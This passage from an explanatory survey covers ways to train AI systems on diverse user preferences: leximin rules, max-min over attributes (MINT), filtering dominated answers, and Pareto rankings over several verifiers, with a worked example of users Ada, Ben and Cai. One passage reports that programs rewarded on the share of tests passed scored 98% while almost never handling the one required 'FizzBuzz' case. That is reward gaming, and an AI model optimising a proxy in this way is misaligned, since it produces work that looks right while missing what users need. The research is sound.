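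*Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026), a study of fair prediction, shows that under certain conditions leximin gives a unique, Pareto-efficient result. The paper applies leximin to each person's gain over their fallback divided by the largest gain they could get, a measure taken from a solution in bargaining theory. This division also removes the dependence on scale. With fallbacks of 0 and the original menu, Q gives Dana 80% of her largest possible gain and everyone else at least that percentage of theirs. P gives Cai only 48%, so the rule picks Q. The fallbacks now affect the result, as they did with Nash welfare.

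Max-min training also needs an accurate reward for the group it is meant to protect. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) reports that as the minority's share of the data falls, max-min training produces answers that score worse for that minority. A likely reason is that a small group supplies too few comparisons to train an accurate reward.

*MINT* (Tu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) applies max-min to attributes instead of people. For each turn in a conversation, the system generates eight replies, and a language model scores each one for practical progress and emotional quality. The replies are ranked by the lower of their two scores, and the system is trained to prefer the top reply to the bottom one. Ties are common and are broken by the sum of the two scores, so a reply can't win if another equals it on one attribute and beats it on the other.

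In conversations about emotional problems, the average weaker score rose from 0.37 to 0.64, and both attributes improved. In price negotiations, it rose from 0.58 to 0.66. The same language model produced both the training and test scores, so part of the gain may reflect that model's quirks.

This rule can rank a balanced answer above one that every user prefers. An answer at (5.1, 5.1) would beat Q, because its weaker score is 5.1 and Q's is 5. But Ada, Ben and Cai would get utilities of 15.3, 10.2 and 15.3 from the balanced answer, compared with 21, 13 and 18 from Q, so all three would reject it.

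### Filtering out dominated answers

A designer can also use dominance among users directly, by having the system generate several candidates, measure their attributes and discard any candidate if another scores higher under every estimated user weight vector. The table shows how each switch between the original four answers changes each user's utility.

| Switch | Ada | Ben | Cai | Consequence |
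|---|---|---|---|---|
| P to Q | +1 | +3 | +8 | Discard P |
| P to R | −2 | +3 | +11 | None |
| P to S | −10 | 0 | +10 | None |
| Q to R | −3 | 0 | +3 | None |
| S to Q | +11 | +3 | −2 | None |
| S to R | +8 | +3 | +1 | Discard S |

Q and R remain. The filter always leaves at least one candidate, because unanimous preferences cannot form a cycle. The designer can then use any score to choose among the remaining candidates, even thoroughness alone, which selects Q. The filter therefore fixes the original failure without replacing the score.

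Testing Ada and Cai would have been enough. Ben's weights are a third of the sum of theirs, so he likes any switch that they both like. In general, the filter needs only the weights at the edges of the preference cone, and the designer doesn't have to know which users have them.

Placing those edges far apart is safer for people with unusual tastes, but it removes fewer bad answers. If the designer wrongly believes that someone would give up only 0.3 units of thoroughness for a unit of brevity, the filter keeps P, because such a person would prefer it to Q. If the designer thinks that everyone's rate is between 1.1 and 2, the filter discards Q, which is Ada's favourite. The filter also keeps P if Dana is in the group, unless the designer accepts near-unanimity.

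The filter can compare only the candidates it has, so it keeps P if the system never writes Q. It also treats each question separately, so it would miss that everyone rejects the policy of adding jokes, sources and follow-up questions.

Filtering on attributes alone is more common and much weaker. In *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Lee, Li and colleagues (2025) generate several images for each prompt and score them with several reward models. They convert each score into an average win rate against the other images to make the scales comparable. They then train the image generator to favour undominated images over dominated ones.

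The researchers' tests show why using several scores matters. When they trained a generator on an aesthetic score alone with a standard method, its images beat the original model's in 81.8% of comparisons on that score, but in only 46.4% of comparisons on how well the images matched the prompt.

However, this filter would keep all four answers if applied to thoroughness and brevity, because none is attribute-dominated, so it would not steer the system away from writing P. The filter doesn't require estimating anyone's weights, but it also can't take into account that even Ada would accept the switch to Q.

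Attribute dominance works better when one answer can satisfy every requirement. In *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) train models on tasks with several pass-or-fail tests. Suppose three programs have results (1, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0), where 1 is a pass. The first passes every test the third passes and one more, so it is better. The second passes a test the others fail and fails one they pass, so it isn't ranked against either. Training raises the total probability of the three complete rankings that put the first program above the third. A reward for the number of passes would also put the first above the second.

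In one experiment, a small model had to complete a program that replaces multiples of one number with "Fizz", multiples of another with "Buzz", and multiples of both with "FizzBuzz". Each number from 1 to 60 was a separate test. The new method reached a 90% chance of writing a correct program in every run, after about 100,000 attempts. Rewarding only complete success never reached that level in 512,000 attempts, and rewarding the share of tests passed reached it in 7 of 15 runs.

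A program can pass a large share of its tests while missing a requirement entirely. In a version of FizzBuzz that used the numbers 3 and 11, 33 was the only tested number that called for "FizzBuzz". After 153,600 attempts, programs trained with the share of tests passed as the reward passed 98% of the tests on average, but had a 0.03% chance of handling 33 correctly. With the new method, the chance was 99.3%.

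The training objective accepts any partial ranking without cycles, so a designer could instead supply one based on dominance among users. For the original menu, the objective would then favour the 6 of 24 rankings that put Q above P and R above S, and leave the choice between Q and R open. Yamashita and colleagues did not test this.

### Missing attributes, uncertain weights and shared answers

None of these designs can account for an attribute that neither the scores nor people's judgments reflect. Suppose the question is medical and only P mentions a dangerous drug interaction. If Ada, Ben and Cai knew this, they might all want P, but a filter based on thoroughness and brevity would discard it, and would then do worse than the thoroughness score it was meant to correct. Adjustable weights have the same limit, because a user cannot ask for more accuracy if none of the rewards measures it.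 Rame and colleagues show that their mixtures can suit any user whose preferences are a weighted sum of the given rewards, but they have no such result for other users. Rewards learned from comparisons can pick up attributes that nobody listed, if the answers differed in those attributes and people noticed.

Personalised rewards also need a good estimate of each person's weights, which the PRISM data could not provide. Fixed weights and filtering require less, since they can rely on how much people in the group differ. Letting users set the weights avoids this estimation, but users must then find the right setting by trial and error.

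When people share an output, knowing everyone's weights exactly is not enough to choose it. If Ada, Ben and Cai need one summary for the minutes of a meeting, and Ada wants Q while Cai wants R, the system cannot give both the length they want. Filtering can rule out P and S, but the three users still have to agree on how to choose between Q and R.
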